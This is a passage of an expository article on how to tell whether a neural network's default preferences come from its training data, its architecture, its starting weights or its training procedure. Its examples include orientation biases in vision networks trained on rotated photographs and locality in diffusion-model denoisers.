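# Telling priors learned from data apart from priors built into the architecture of trained models

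## Data, architecture and the other sources of a model's defaults

A default preference is the kind of answer a trained machine-learning model tends to favour when its input or training data leaves more than one answer open. For example, an image classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs could in principle combine any pixels, but many such classifiers mostly combine nearby pixels, at least in their early stages. A classifier may have learned this preference from photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object and distant ones often do not, or its designers may have built it so that the early stages cannot compare distant pixels.

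Some models' defaults are built into the architecture, and others are learned from data. Convolutional networks, long the standard image classifiers, are designed so that their early stages combine information only within small neighbourhoods of the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) presented the vision transformer, a classifier that cuts an image into square patches and starts training with no information about which patches are neighbours. During training, the vectors that mark the patches' positions became more similar for patches that were closer together. Some early components drew mainly on nearby patches, though others drew on most of the image. A default towards using nearby parts of an image can therefore be built in or learned, and which of these happened cannot be determined from the finished model's behaviour.

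A data-inherited prior is a default that reflects regularities in the training data and changes when they change. An architecture-imposed prior is a default that comes from the network's design and persists when the training data change. New data can correct a data-inherited prior, but correcting an architecture-imposed one may require a different network.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers and units there are, which units connect to which, and which connections share a weight.

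Training sets the weights. It requires data, which for a classifier usually means images with their correct labels. It also requires an objective, a formula that turns the network's errors on those data into a single number (the loss), and an optimiser, the rule that changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Most optimisers are forms of gradient descent, which computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small random batch of examples at a time. Adam, a popular alternative, also adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

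The multilayer perceptron, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, has the fewest built-in assumptions. For a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, a layer with as many outputs as inputs has about a million weights. A convolutional layer can use just nine, in a 3-by-3 grid that slides across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, identify two assumptions in this design. One is locality, because each output depends only on a small neighbourhood. The other is that the same rule applies everywhere, so that when a pattern moves across the image, the layer's response moves with it, a property called translation equivariance. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that when such an assumption fits the problem, it can provide exact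 guarantees that no amount of training data can.

A transformer, an architecture that came from language processing, takes in a sequence of vectors. Each layer replaces every vector with a weighted mixture of the whole sequence, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. This operation, self-attention, can combine vectors at any distance in one step. It does not account for their order, so designers add a position embedding, a vector that marks the place, to each item. A vision transformer with 16-pixel patches turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a sequence of 196 vectors. Cutting the image into patches builds in a little locality, because it groups neighbouring pixels. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removed this locality by feeding transformers individual pixels, and the results were better than those of comparable networks with locality in the design. Designers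 can evidently leave locality out without harm, at least in the tasks of that study.

### A prior over functions

No finite set of examples determines the right answer for new inputs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, give an example with 128 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. A learner that knows 64 of the labels can fill in the rest in 2^64 ways, and picking one of these at random does no better than chance. To do better, the learner must favour some solutions over others. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) traces this point to a 1980 report by Tom Mitchell and to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. This preference is usually called inductive bias, which Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive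 Bias*, define as the factors other than the data that influence which solution a network finds.

Probability theory gives the idea an exact form. Let f be a function, meaning a complete assignment of answers to inputs, and let D be the training data. Bayes' rule then reads

P(f|D) ∝ P(D|f) P(f)

Here P(f) is the prior, the probability of the function f before any data arrive, and P(f|D) is the posterior, its probability after the data D arrive. P(D|f) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if f is the true function. If the labels contain no errors, the likelihood is 1 for every function that fits all the training examples and 0 for all others. The functions that fit then differ in posterior probability only because their priors differ.

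In an invented example, objects are red or blue and square or triangular, and the learner answers yes or no for each. The training set contains only red squares, labelled yes, and blue triangles, labelled no. Of the 16 possible functions, four fit: "yes if red", "yes if square", "yes only if both" and "yes if either". If their prior probabilities are 0.12, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives posteriors of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The learner therefore answers yes to a red triangle with probability 0.7, although the training set contains no red triangles. A single red triangle labelled no would rule out "yes if red", however high its prior.

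The word "prior" has two senses here. In the first, P(f) precedes the training data D, so it contains nothing learned from D. In the second, the tendencies a trained model learned from D act as a prior relative to each new input. "Data-inherited prior" uses the word in the second sense.

For a neural network, P(f) has a natural meaning: it is the probability that the network computes f when its weights come at random from the distribution used to start training. In symbols,

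P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where θ stands for the weights, N(θ) for the function that the network computes with them, p(θ) for the distribution of starting weights, and the bracket counts 1 if the equality holds and 0 if not. The architecture enters through N and the starting weights through p. Measurements on small networks show that this prior strongly favours simple functions.

In practice, however, networks are trained by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until a set fits the data, so the relevant quantity is the probability that a given optimiser, started from random weights, ends at the function f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated this probability by training many networks, typically between 10,000 and a million for each setting, and counting how often each function appeared. They counted two networks as the same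 function if they gave the same labels on a test set. The resulting frequencies agreed closely with an estimate of the Bayesian posterior for several architectures and optimisers, with smaller deviations that depended on settings such as batch size. On this evidence, the random-weight prior is a good first approximation to which functions an optimiser tends to find, although the tasks were two-way classifications on small data sets.

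The approximation can also fail badly. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied only the scale of the random starting weights. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps) and batches of 128, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Yet accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, so the networks had learned different functions. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) left the gap essentially unchanged. It shrank to 4.3 points under Adam and vanished under a well-tuned SGD recipe. In practice, then, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, as modified by the training procedure, act as the prior.

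### What "data or architecture" leaves out

Many models start training with weights from an earlier run on other data rather than random weights, so a preference that the current data cannot explain may be a prior learned from the earlier data. Starting weights can also matter more than architecture. When Bencomo and colleagues tuned the starting weights on many related tasks, performance gaps between four architectures shrank and in some cases disappeared.

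The training procedure covers the objective, the optimiser, the length of training and data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples, such as mirrored images. Augmentation is hard to classify because it changes what the network receives but not the raw data. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser changes the solution a network reaches, not only how fast it gets there. In one demonstration, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another, using SGD, a variant of Adam, or Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how the weights affect one another. From the same starting weights, the Shampoo network developed internal representations with fewer effective dimensions and retained the earlier tasks better. The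 demonstration is small, and they present their examples more as thought experiments than as proof. Still, the data, architecture and starting weights were all the same, so a two-way choice between data and architecture cannot account for the difference.

### Four comparisons

Researchers have four basic ways to find out where a default comes from, each of which holds some of the sources fixed. Suppose a trained classifier classifies by colour when colour and shape conflict.

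The untrained control is the same network with random weights. If it already has a bias toward colour, that bias does not require training data and may come from the architecture or from the distribution of starting weights. The trained network's bias may still have a different source, since training can erase an initial bias and replace it with a learned one.

If the untrained network shows no lean, it is tempting to conclude that the data are responsible. This does not follow, because an architecture may act only through learning. The clearest proof comes from linear networks, which omit the non-linear step. Their output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a single list of coefficients, β, describes it completely. Fully connected and convolutional versions can both produce every possible β, as Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional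 Networks*, point out, so they express exactly the same functions. Gradient descent nonetheless leads them to different ones. On two-class data that many different β separate perfectly, the fully connected network tends toward the β that solves

minimise ‖β‖₂ subject to yₙ⟨β, xₙ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example n

where xₙ is an input, yₙ is its label (+1 or −1) and ‖β‖₂ is the ordinary length of β. The solution is the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. In a two-layer convolutional network the penalty falls instead on the frequency components of β, and it favours a β that consists of few frequencies. More layers make this preference stronger. The reason is that gradient descent adjusts the weights and not β itself, and the same small step in the weights moves β differently in the two designs.

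Their theorems assume that training converges in a well-behaved way. Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi (2020), in *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks*, dropped much of that assumption and also trained three linear architectures from the same initial β on the same regression data. The networks followed different paths and reached different exact fits. All three computed the same function before training, so an untrained control would have shown no difference between them, even though their architectures caused the later difference.

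In a data swap, the researcher trains the same architecture on data in which one regularity is different, for instance with the objects' colours shuffled. If the model's preference for colour weakens, the data contribute to it in that architecture, though another architecture might respond differently. If the preference persists, the cause may be the architecture, but it may also be the starting weights, the training procedure or a related regularity that the swap left in place.

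An architecture swap trains different architectures on the same data. If nothing else differs, a difference in preference points to the design, but this condition is hard to meet. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both their transformers and their convolutional networks with Adam, which is not common practice for convolutional networks, because they found that it worked slightly better for theirs. Identical settings are not always a fair comparison, since a setting that suits one design may handicap another, but tuning each design separately introduces a second difference. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a study of image generators, uses a single architecture because controlled comparison is "delicate". Agreement between architectures is also inconclusive, because it may come from the data or from a component or optimiser that the networks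 share.

With an ambiguous training set, such as the red squares and blue triangles above, two rules fit the training data equally well, and only new test items show which one the network learned. The labels cannot have decided between the rules, so the choice reflects inductive bias. The method does not separate the influence of the architecture from that of the starting weights or the training procedure. If the starting weights come from earlier training, the choice may even reflect the earlier data. One rule may also be easier to read off the input than the other, since a single pixel shows colour but not shape.

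### Adding and interacting

Training two architectures on each of two datasets gives four networks, and comparing them can show whether it makes sense to divide a preference between data and architecture. The two tables below give invented figures for the percentage of test items on which a network follows colour when colour and shape conflict. Data A show every object under white light, and data B show the objects under lamps of many tints.

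| Invented example 1 | Data A | Data B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture X | 80 | 40 |
| Architecture Y | 70 | 30 |

Going from A to B lowers the figure by 40 points in either architecture, and going from X to Y lowers it by 10 points on either data set. The effects add, so it is reasonable to attribute 40 points to the change of data and 10 to the change of architecture. But the sizes of these effects depend on which data sets and architectures are compared. With milder tints, the data effect might have been 5 points, and the architecture would have looked like the larger influence.

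| Invented example 2 | Data A | Data B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture X | 80 | 40 |
| Architecture Y | 40 | 40 |

Here changing the data makes a difference of 40 points in X and none in Y, and changing the architecture makes a difference of 40 points on A and none on B. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the data depends on the architecture. Averaging would attribute 20 points to each source, but no two networks in the table differ by 20 points. The extra preference for colour appears only when X and A occur together, so it cannot be meaningfully divided into shares. A different scale of measurement would not remove the interaction, because a change from 40 to 40 is zero on any scale. A team could measure correctly and still report that the data make no difference if it worked only with Y, or that the architecture makes no difference if it worked only with B.

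Interactions of this form occur in real networks. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) built a task in which the two classes form concentric circles on a plane in a high-dimensional space, with only noise in the remaining directions. Rotating the plane changes the data but not the form of the problem. A sufficiently wide multilayer perceptron learned the circular boundary at every orientation. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, generalised only when both axes of the plane lay along directions to which its architecture made it sensitive, and it seldom generalised when the orientation was chosen at random.

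The size of the data set can reverse the ranking of two architectures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network, using similar amounts of computation, on subsets of a collection of about 300 million images. The transformer did much worse with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. Researchers who ran the architecture swap only at 9 million images would have disagreed with those who ran it only at 90 million about which design generalises better.

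## Sensitivity to horizontal and vertical lines in vision networks

People notice a small tilt more easily in a line that is nearly horizontal or vertical than in a diagonal one. Psychologists call this the oblique effect, and it also occurs in cats, octopuses and goldfish. Image classifiers develop a similar pattern during training. One possible cause is the photographs they learn from, in which horizontal and vertical edges are more common than diagonal ones. Another is the design of the networks, which process an image as a square grid of pixels with horizontal rows and vertical columns. Rotating the training photographs helps to separate the two causes because it tilts the edges but not the grid.

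A network can develop sensitivity to an orientation together with a default preference for it, though the two are distinct. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, trained a network to reconstruct small striped patches in which horizontal and vertical stripes were the most common. The network became most sensitive to changes near those two orientations. When noise hid the stripes, it reconstructed them as roughly horizontal or vertical, whatever their true orientation.

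### Edges in scenes and orientation in the brain

Vision scientists call horizontal and vertical orientations cardinal and diagonal ones oblique. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) notes that cardinal edges are more common than oblique edges in both natural and human-made scenes. In *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, Hunter, Wong and Oakes (2026) cite evidence that cardinal edges already dominate what infants see at three weeks of age.

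The efficient coding hypothesis connects these scene statistics to the oblique effect. It holds that a sensory system with limited resources should devote more of them to the inputs that occur most often. In its mathematical form the hypothesis uses Fisher information, J(θ), which measures how reliably a set of responses reveals a small change in the orientation θ. If p(θ) is the relative frequency of edges at that orientation, the prediction is

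√J(θ) ∝ p(θ)

The smallest difference in orientation an observer can detect is proportional to 1/√J(θ), where J(θ) is the Fisher information at orientation θ. If vertical edges were 1.5 times as common as diagonal ones, the Fisher information should be 2.25 times as high at vertical as at diagonal orientations, and the smallest detectable tilt should be two-thirds as large.

Psychophysicists have also estimated the prior that people apply to orientation. They showed five observers two arrays of striped patches and asked whether the right-hand array was tilted clockwise or counter-clockwise relative to the left. In some arrays all the patches had the same orientation, and in others the orientations varied with a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. Observers perceived a varied array as closer to horizontal or vertical, whichever was nearer, than a uniform array with the same average tilt.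 The difference reached 12 degrees at orientations between the diagonals and the horizontal or vertical.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to infer an observer's prior from such errors. The researchers used comparisons between equally noisy arrays to estimate how imprecise the observer's measurements were, then searched for the prior that, combined with this imprecision, best reproduced the errors. Every observer's prior peaked at horizontal and vertical and closely resembled the distribution of edge orientations that the researchers measured in a large collection of photographs. A simulated observer using the photographs' distribution as its prior predicted the pooled judgments even better than one using the prior recovered from those judgments.

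This match is only a correlation, because the researchers did not change what the observers had seen during their lives. People may learn the prior from experience, or evolution may have built it in. The anatomy of the eye and the organs of balance also gives the cardinal axes a special status, which could produce a preference for them regardless of scene statistics.

Experiments on animals come closer to a data swap. Hunter and colleagues summarise classic studies in which kittens grew up seeing only horizontal or only vertical lines. The kittens became behaviourally blind to the perpendicular orientation, and a disproportionate share of their orientation-selective neurons responded best to the orientation they had seen. These neural biases persisted through years of normal vision. But other rearing experiments suggest an innate component. Animals that see only diagonal lines keep some neurons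 tuned to horizontal and vertical lines, and cats that grow up in darkness can have an even larger excess of such neurons than normal cats.

Artificial networks allow tighter control, but finding the human pattern in a network does not by itself reveal where the pattern came from. In *Sparse predictive-coding networks account for Bayesian and ‘anti-Bayesian’ effects*, Brugger and Teufel (2024) trained 40 single-layer networks on ordinary photographs. The networks developed far more units tuned to horizontal and vertical orientations than to oblique ones, and they reproduced the oblique effect. But all the photographs were upright, so horizontal and vertical edges lined up with the pixel grid, and either the photographs or the grid could have produced the bias.

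Klimmasch, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*, imitated the animal experiments in a simulated agent with two movable eyes. Blurring the horizontal edges in its input removed the usual peak of units tuned to horizontal and increased the number tuned to vertical. Blurring the vertical edges had the opposite effect. These results show that the input affects the tuning, but Klimmasch and colleagues could not rule out that the pixel grid contributed to the excess of units tuned to horizontal and vertical that they found with normal input.

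### Training on rotated photographs

*Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience* (Henderson and Serences, 2021) tests whether the preference for horizontal and vertical lines comes from edges in the training photographs or from the grid. Henderson and Serences trained VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, on three versions of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. One version was upright, and the other two were rotated counter-clockwise by 22.5 and 45 degrees. A preference caused by the photographs should rotate with them, while one that comes from the grid should stay at horizontal and vertical.

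A square image has horizontal and vertical borders even when its contents are tilted, so Henderson and Serences applied a circular mask that faded each photograph into a grey background. They also left out random mirroring, which would have undermined the 22.5-degree condition in particular by turning left tilts into right tilts. They then measured the edges in the masked images and confirmed that the most common orientations had moved by the intended angle.

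For each version of the data, the researchers trained four networks from different random starting weights, 12 in all, and used four untrained networks as controls. They made the test images by randomly rotating photographs and filtering them to keep only a narrow band of orientations. Each test set had 48 images at each of 180 orientations, one degree apart.

The measurement was Fisher information. For a single unit i it is

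FIᵢ(θ) = (∂fᵢ/∂θ)² / vᵢ(θ)

where fᵢ(θ) is the unit's average response to orientation θ and vᵢ(θ) is the variance of its responses to different images at that orientation. A unit contributes a lot of information where its average response changes steeply with orientation and varies little from image to image. Adding up all the units in a layer gives the information in that layer. Henderson and Serences then computed a bias index:

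FIB = (FI_peaks − FI_baseline) / (FI_peaks + FI_baseline)

FI_peaks is the information within 10 degrees of the orientations of interest, which are 0 and 90 degrees for the cardinal version of the index. The other two versions rotate this pair counter-clockwise by 22.5 or 45 degrees. FI_baseline is the information within 10 degrees of 22.5 and 112.5 degrees. The index runs from −1 to +1, and a value of 0.5 means that the peaks hold three times as much information as the baseline. The baseline lies halfway between the cardinals and the diagonals, so the index does not directly compare the two. The indices for upright and 45-degree training are comparable because the baseline is equally far from the expected peaks of each.

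The networks' preferred orientations depended on the photographs they were trained on. In networks trained on upright images, information peaked near horizontal and vertical. In those trained on rotated images, the curve had a similar shape, but its peaks shifted to the orientations most common in those images. The tuning of individual units also followed the training images. More units were tuned to the common orientations, and those units tended to respond to a narrower range of angles.

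The match with efficient coding was not exact. In the deeper layers, information was highest a few degrees to either side of the most common orientations and dipped at those orientations. Many units responded most strongly to the common orientations, and a response changes little around its maximum, so it carries little information about small tilts. Henderson and Serences suggest that for classifying objects, detecting a common orientation may matter more than measuring it precisely.

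The deep layers of the untrained networks had a weak cardinal bias. Henderson and Serences tentatively attribute it to the square image grid, the square filters or pooling, which summarises small square regions of a layer's output. At the deepest layer, the index was more than five times as large in a VGG-16 trained on ordinary upright photographs. The untrained networks also had no excess of units tuned to the cardinals, so their bias must have arisen in a different way.

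These observations do not exclude an architectural effect that appears only during training. Better evidence comes from the size of the learned biases, which were similar after upright and rotated training. If the architecture had added a large cardinal preference, it would have strengthened the bias in the upright networks and weakened it in the 45-degree ones. The preference in VGG-16 under these conditions is therefore mainly a prior learned from the data.

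### A preference that moved only in part

Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, also trained networks on ImageNet photographs rotated by 45 degrees. They measured a layer's sensitivity to orientation θ as the sum of (∂yᵢ/∂θ)² over its units, where yᵢ is the response of unit i. This sum is the Fisher information if every unit has the same amount of noise. The networks trained on rotated photographs lost sensitivity near the cardinals (horizontal and vertical) and gained it near the diagonals, but they kept some of their extra sensitivity to the cardinals.

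Benjamin and colleagues found that overlapping pooling makes a network more sensitive to horizontal and vertical lines, independently of learning. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, each pooling window is three units wide, but neighbouring windows are only two units apart. Every second row and column therefore falls into two windows and is counted twice, which creates a horizontal and vertical pattern in the layer's output. This part of the sensitivity is a prior built into the architecture, and a different pooling design could remove it.

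Benjamin and colleagues found no cardinal preference in untrained versions of VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, so these controls did not indicate that the shift would be incomplete. Shuffling the weights of trained networks within each layer also removed the preference, so the sizes of the weights alone did not produce it.

Several differences in method could explain why the two rotation experiments disagree about how far the preference moves. The pooling windows in VGG-16 do not overlap, so the effect that Benjamin and colleagues identified should not arise in Henderson and Serences's networks. Benjamin and colleagues also do not describe using a circular mask, so the borders of the square frame may have added horizontal and vertical edges to both versions of their data. If so, some of the preference that did not move with the rotation was learned from the images.

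An invented example shows how one might divide a partial shift into two parts. Let the index be a network's sensitivity near the cardinals minus its sensitivity near the diagonals, divided by the sum of the two. Suppose it is +0.30 after upright training and −0.10 after training on photographs rotated by 45 degrees. Let d be the part that follows the data and s the part that stays. A 45-degree rotation exchanges cardinals and diagonals, so it reverses the sign of d:

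s + d = +0.30

s − d = −0.10

Adding the equations gives s = 0.10, and subtracting them gives d = 0.20. Two-thirds of the upright network's preference would then come from the data and one-third from something that did not rotate. That third need not come from the architecture, since the starting weights, the training procedure and the image borders also stayed the same.

The calculation assumes that the two parts add, which means that s is the same whichever photographs the network sees and that rotation reverses d without changing its size. Two measurements cannot test this assumption. In a rival account, the architecture has no preference of its own but makes the network learn cardinal regularities three times as strongly as diagonal ones. A regularity that produces an index of −0.10 when it is diagonal would then produce +0.30 when it is cardinal, which gives exactly the same two results.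 A third training set, in which every photograph is rotated by a different random angle, would distinguish the accounts:

| Training photographs | Parts that add | Architecture that multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| All rotated by 45° | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Each rotated by a random angle | +0.10 | 0 |

If the second account is right, the preference is an interaction, and calling one-third of it architectural would be a mistake. Both rotation experiments used only fixed angles, so they do not show which account is right.

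### Motion and colour

Rideaux and Welchman (2020) included training data without any favoured orientation in *But Still It Moves*, a study of moving images. They trained a small convolutional network called MotionNet to identify the direction and speed of moving image patches. They cut the patches from 200 photographs and moved them up, down, left, right and in the four diagonal directions at eight speeds. Each combination of direction and speed had 1,000 sequences, so all eight directions were equally common. They also chose the speeds so that every movement required interpolation between pixels, because otherwise the network could have used the slight blur from interpolation to identify the diagonal directions.

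MotionNet developed more units that preferred cardinal directions of motion, even though its training set contained no imbalance in direction. Rideaux and Welchman suspected that this preference came from the edges in the photographs rather than from the architecture. When an edge passes through a small window, only its movement at right angles to itself is visible, so a vertical edge mainly reveals horizontal motion and a horizontal edge mainly reveals vertical motion. Photographs with many cardinal edges therefore provide many clear examples of cardinal motion, even if every direction is equally common.

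They tested the idea by training ten networks on each of several data sets. Units in the networks trained on photographs rotated by 45 degrees preferred diagonal directions. With moving round dots, which have no dominant orientation, the preferences were spread evenly. Stretching the dots along the cardinal axes restored the cardinal preference, and stretching them diagonally produced a diagonal one.

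The result with round dots is the kind of third measurement the invented example lacked. It indicates that this architecture adds little or no directional preference, although MotionNet has only one convolutional layer and dots are much simpler than photographs. A data swap that changed only how often each motion direction occurred would not have changed the real cause, the orientation of the edges.

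Testing sensitivity to hue avoids the effects of the pixel grid. Hues form a circle, as orientations do, but a pixel's hue has nothing to do with the rows and columns of the image. Benjamin and colleagues found that a trained ResNet18 was more sensitive to changes in hue around the hues most common in ImageNet. When they shifted the hue of every pixel in the training images by 90 degrees around the colour circle and trained the network again, its sensitivity shifted correspondingly.

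The network's design is not completely neutral about colour either, because it receives each image as separate red, green and blue values. But those three channels stay the same when the hues of the photographs change, so a preference that came from them should not have shifted. The hue experiment is therefore the cleaner evidence that networks become more sensitive to common features because those features are common. It cannot show how much the grid contributes to the preference for horizontal and vertical lines.

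### The learning rule as a third source

Benjamin and colleagues propose that networks become more sensitive to features that are common in the data because gradient descent learns those features first, and training stops before the others are learned equally well. Efficient coding would explain the sensitivity by scarce resources, but these networks have spare capacity. Their internal layers contain more units than the image has pixels, and their responses have no noise during testing.

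They demonstrate this with a linear network whose task is to reproduce its input image. The perfect solution is simply to copy every pixel, so nothing in the task or the architecture prevents the network from being equally sensitive to everything. One can describe each image as a sum of fixed patterns, called principal components, some of which vary much more from image to image than others. Let wᵢ be the fraction of component i that the network reproduces and λᵢ the variance of that component across the training images. In the simplest case, with a single layer, a squared-error objective and very small steps, gradient descent changes wᵢ at the rate

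dwᵢ/dt = λᵢ(1 − wᵢ)

If wᵢ starts at 0, then after training time t

wᵢ(t) = 1 − e^(−λᵢt)

If two components have variances 4 and 1, the network reproduces 86% of the first and 39% of the second at t = 0.5. At t = 3 it reproduces almost all of the first and 95% of the second. The difference shrinks as training continues but vanishes only in the limit, so a network trained for any finite time remains more sensitive to the component that varied more.

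The same mechanism operates when the network classifies images, but sensitivity then depends on how useful an orientation is for the task as well as how common it is. Common orientations normally have an additional advantage because the network receives more labelled examples of them. To remove this advantage, Benjamin and colleagues trained a three-layer non-linear network to sort striped images into 60 classes by orientation, and deleted labels at random, more often for the common orientations. They set the deletion rates so that the whole data set contained equal information about every class. The network still became more sensitive to the common orientations, which shows that frequency has an effect beyond the information it provides about the labels.

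On this account, the orientation preference depends on both the data and the training procedure. The photographs determine which orientations the network favours. Gradient descent makes the network more sensitive to orientations that appear more often, and the length of training affects how much of that difference in sensitivity remains. Swapping the training data reveals only the photographs' contribution, because the learning rule stays the same.

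The theory implies that the preference should weaken with long training, and some evidence supports this. In Henderson and Serences's networks trained on upright images, the cardinal index was generally highest after 100,000 training steps and had declined by 400,000. Jeon and colleagues argue that the effect Benjamin and colleagues describe disappears once a network fully converges, unless something restricts its capacity. Their network compresses each image to five numbers, and this bottleneck forces it to keep favouring common orientations.

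That objection applies most directly to the linear networks, where the mathematics leads to the same conclusion. It applies less to ImageNet classifiers, which still have a clear orientation preference after training of ordinary length. The linear theory may not fully explain that preference. It assumes very small starting weights, and Benjamin and colleagues caution that it is not possible to say precisely which features gradient descent will learn first in non-linear networks.

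### Vision transformers

The rotation experiments used convolutional networks, but Benjamin and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was also most sensitive near horizontal and vertical, while an untrained one was not. Finding the same preference in such different architectures suggests that the preference comes from the photographs, but both architectures also take images on a square pixel grid, which could contribute to it.

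Two later studies leave the same ambiguity. In *Orientation Bias and Abstraction in Working Memory*, Bauer, Yizhar and Spitzer (2025) tested six convolutional networks and two transformers on images of rotated everyday objects. The networks' internal representations were biased towards the horizontal and vertical axes, whereas 40 human participants remembered the objects as further from those axes than they had been. All the models were already trained, and Bauer and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their results do not identify the source of the bias.

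Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, fine-tuned a pretrained transformer to report the angle of a line and found the smallest errors at 180 degrees, which is horizontal. Bahador attributes the bias to a combination of pretraining and architecture, but did not compare the network with an untrained one or with one trained on different data. The bias may also come from how the network reports its answer. Bahador converted angles from 0 to 360 degrees into numbers from −1 to 1, so 180 degrees became 0, the middle of the range. A network that answers near the middle when a line is hard to read will make its smallest errors at 180 degrees, even if it has no special sensitivity to horizontal lines.

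Training a transformer on rotated photographs would be a much more direct test. Benjamin and colleagues retrained convolutional networks this way, but not the transformer, because of the expense.

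## Reliance on nearby pixels in image generators

Many image generators build a picture by repeatedly removing noise from it. To estimate the colour of one pixel, a trained generator often relies mainly on the pixels around it. As with image classifiers, this locality could come from the convolutional design that many of these generators have, or the network could have learned it from photographs.

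Researchers can retrain a model on altered images, as in the rotation experiments on line orientation. They can also calculate the best simple noise-removing rule from pixel statistics alone and check whether trained networks follow it.

### Why a perfect denoiser only copies

These generators are called diffusion models. During training, a network called the denoiser learns to estimate clean images from copies with random noise added, ranging from barely visible to strong enough to hide the picture. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, moves a small step towards the denoiser's estimate, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels. If the steps add no further randomness, a model always turns the same starting noise into the same picture, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the results image by image.

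The training objective is the average squared difference between the estimate and the clean image. For a finite training set x₁, …, x_N, there is an exact formula for the denoiser that minimises it. If y is an image with noise of variance σ² in every pixel, the formula is

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The estimate is therefore an average of the training images in which those closest to y count most. Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 10 and 12 from y. When σ² is 10, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and the estimate is a blend. When σ² is 0.1, the nearer image has a weight above 0.999. As the noise falls, the estimate settles on a single training image, so a generator with a perfect denoiser can only reproduce pictures from its training set.

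Trained diffusion models usually produce new pictures, so they must depart from this formula in some systematic way.

### A formula with locality and equivariance built in

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the new pictures these models generate to the two assumptions built into convolution. The first is locality, which here means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output.

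They worked out the best possible denoiser under each constraint. With equivariance alone, the generator can produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, each pixel compares the patch around it with patches at the same location in the training images, so different parts of a picture can settle on different training images. With both constraints, the patches can come from anywhere:

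D_q(y) = Σ_p w_p c_p, with w_p ∝ exp(−‖y_q − p‖² / 2σ²)

Here y_q is the patch around pixel q, p runs over all patches of that size in the training set, and c_p is the central pixel of p. The generated picture is a mosaic of training patches. In the simplest example, the training set contains one all-black and one all-white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. The formula can then generate a huge number of black-and-white patterns, in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it.

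Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula with two kinds of trained convolutional network, ResNets and U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it, which lets it combine information from distant regions. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. For ResNets, the median r² was 0.94 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on small photographs of faces (CelebA). For U-Nets, it was 0.89 on digits and 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The abstract gives a higher figure, 0.95, for the best model on CIFAR-10. The formula also reproduced mistakes such as trousers with three legs, which arise because distant parts of a garment develop independently once the patches are small.

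This accuracy shows that the networks behave locally, but it does not show that convolution is the reason. The theory does not predict the size of the patches, which Kamb and Ganguli instead measured in the trained networks. The patches shrank as the noise fell, to less than about five pixels near the end of generation. The U-Net could have used the whole image at every step, so its design did not require such small patches. The ResNet's design limited each output pixel to a region of at most 17 by 17 pixels in a 32-by-32 image.

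It is also doubtful that convolution prevents copying. In the experiments in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, U-Nets trained long enough on a few thousand CIFAR-10 images began to reproduce them. The training time before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so training on large sets normally ends before copying starts. On this account, the length of training explains why large models do not copy, but not what they learn before training ends.

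### Predicting locality from pixel correlations

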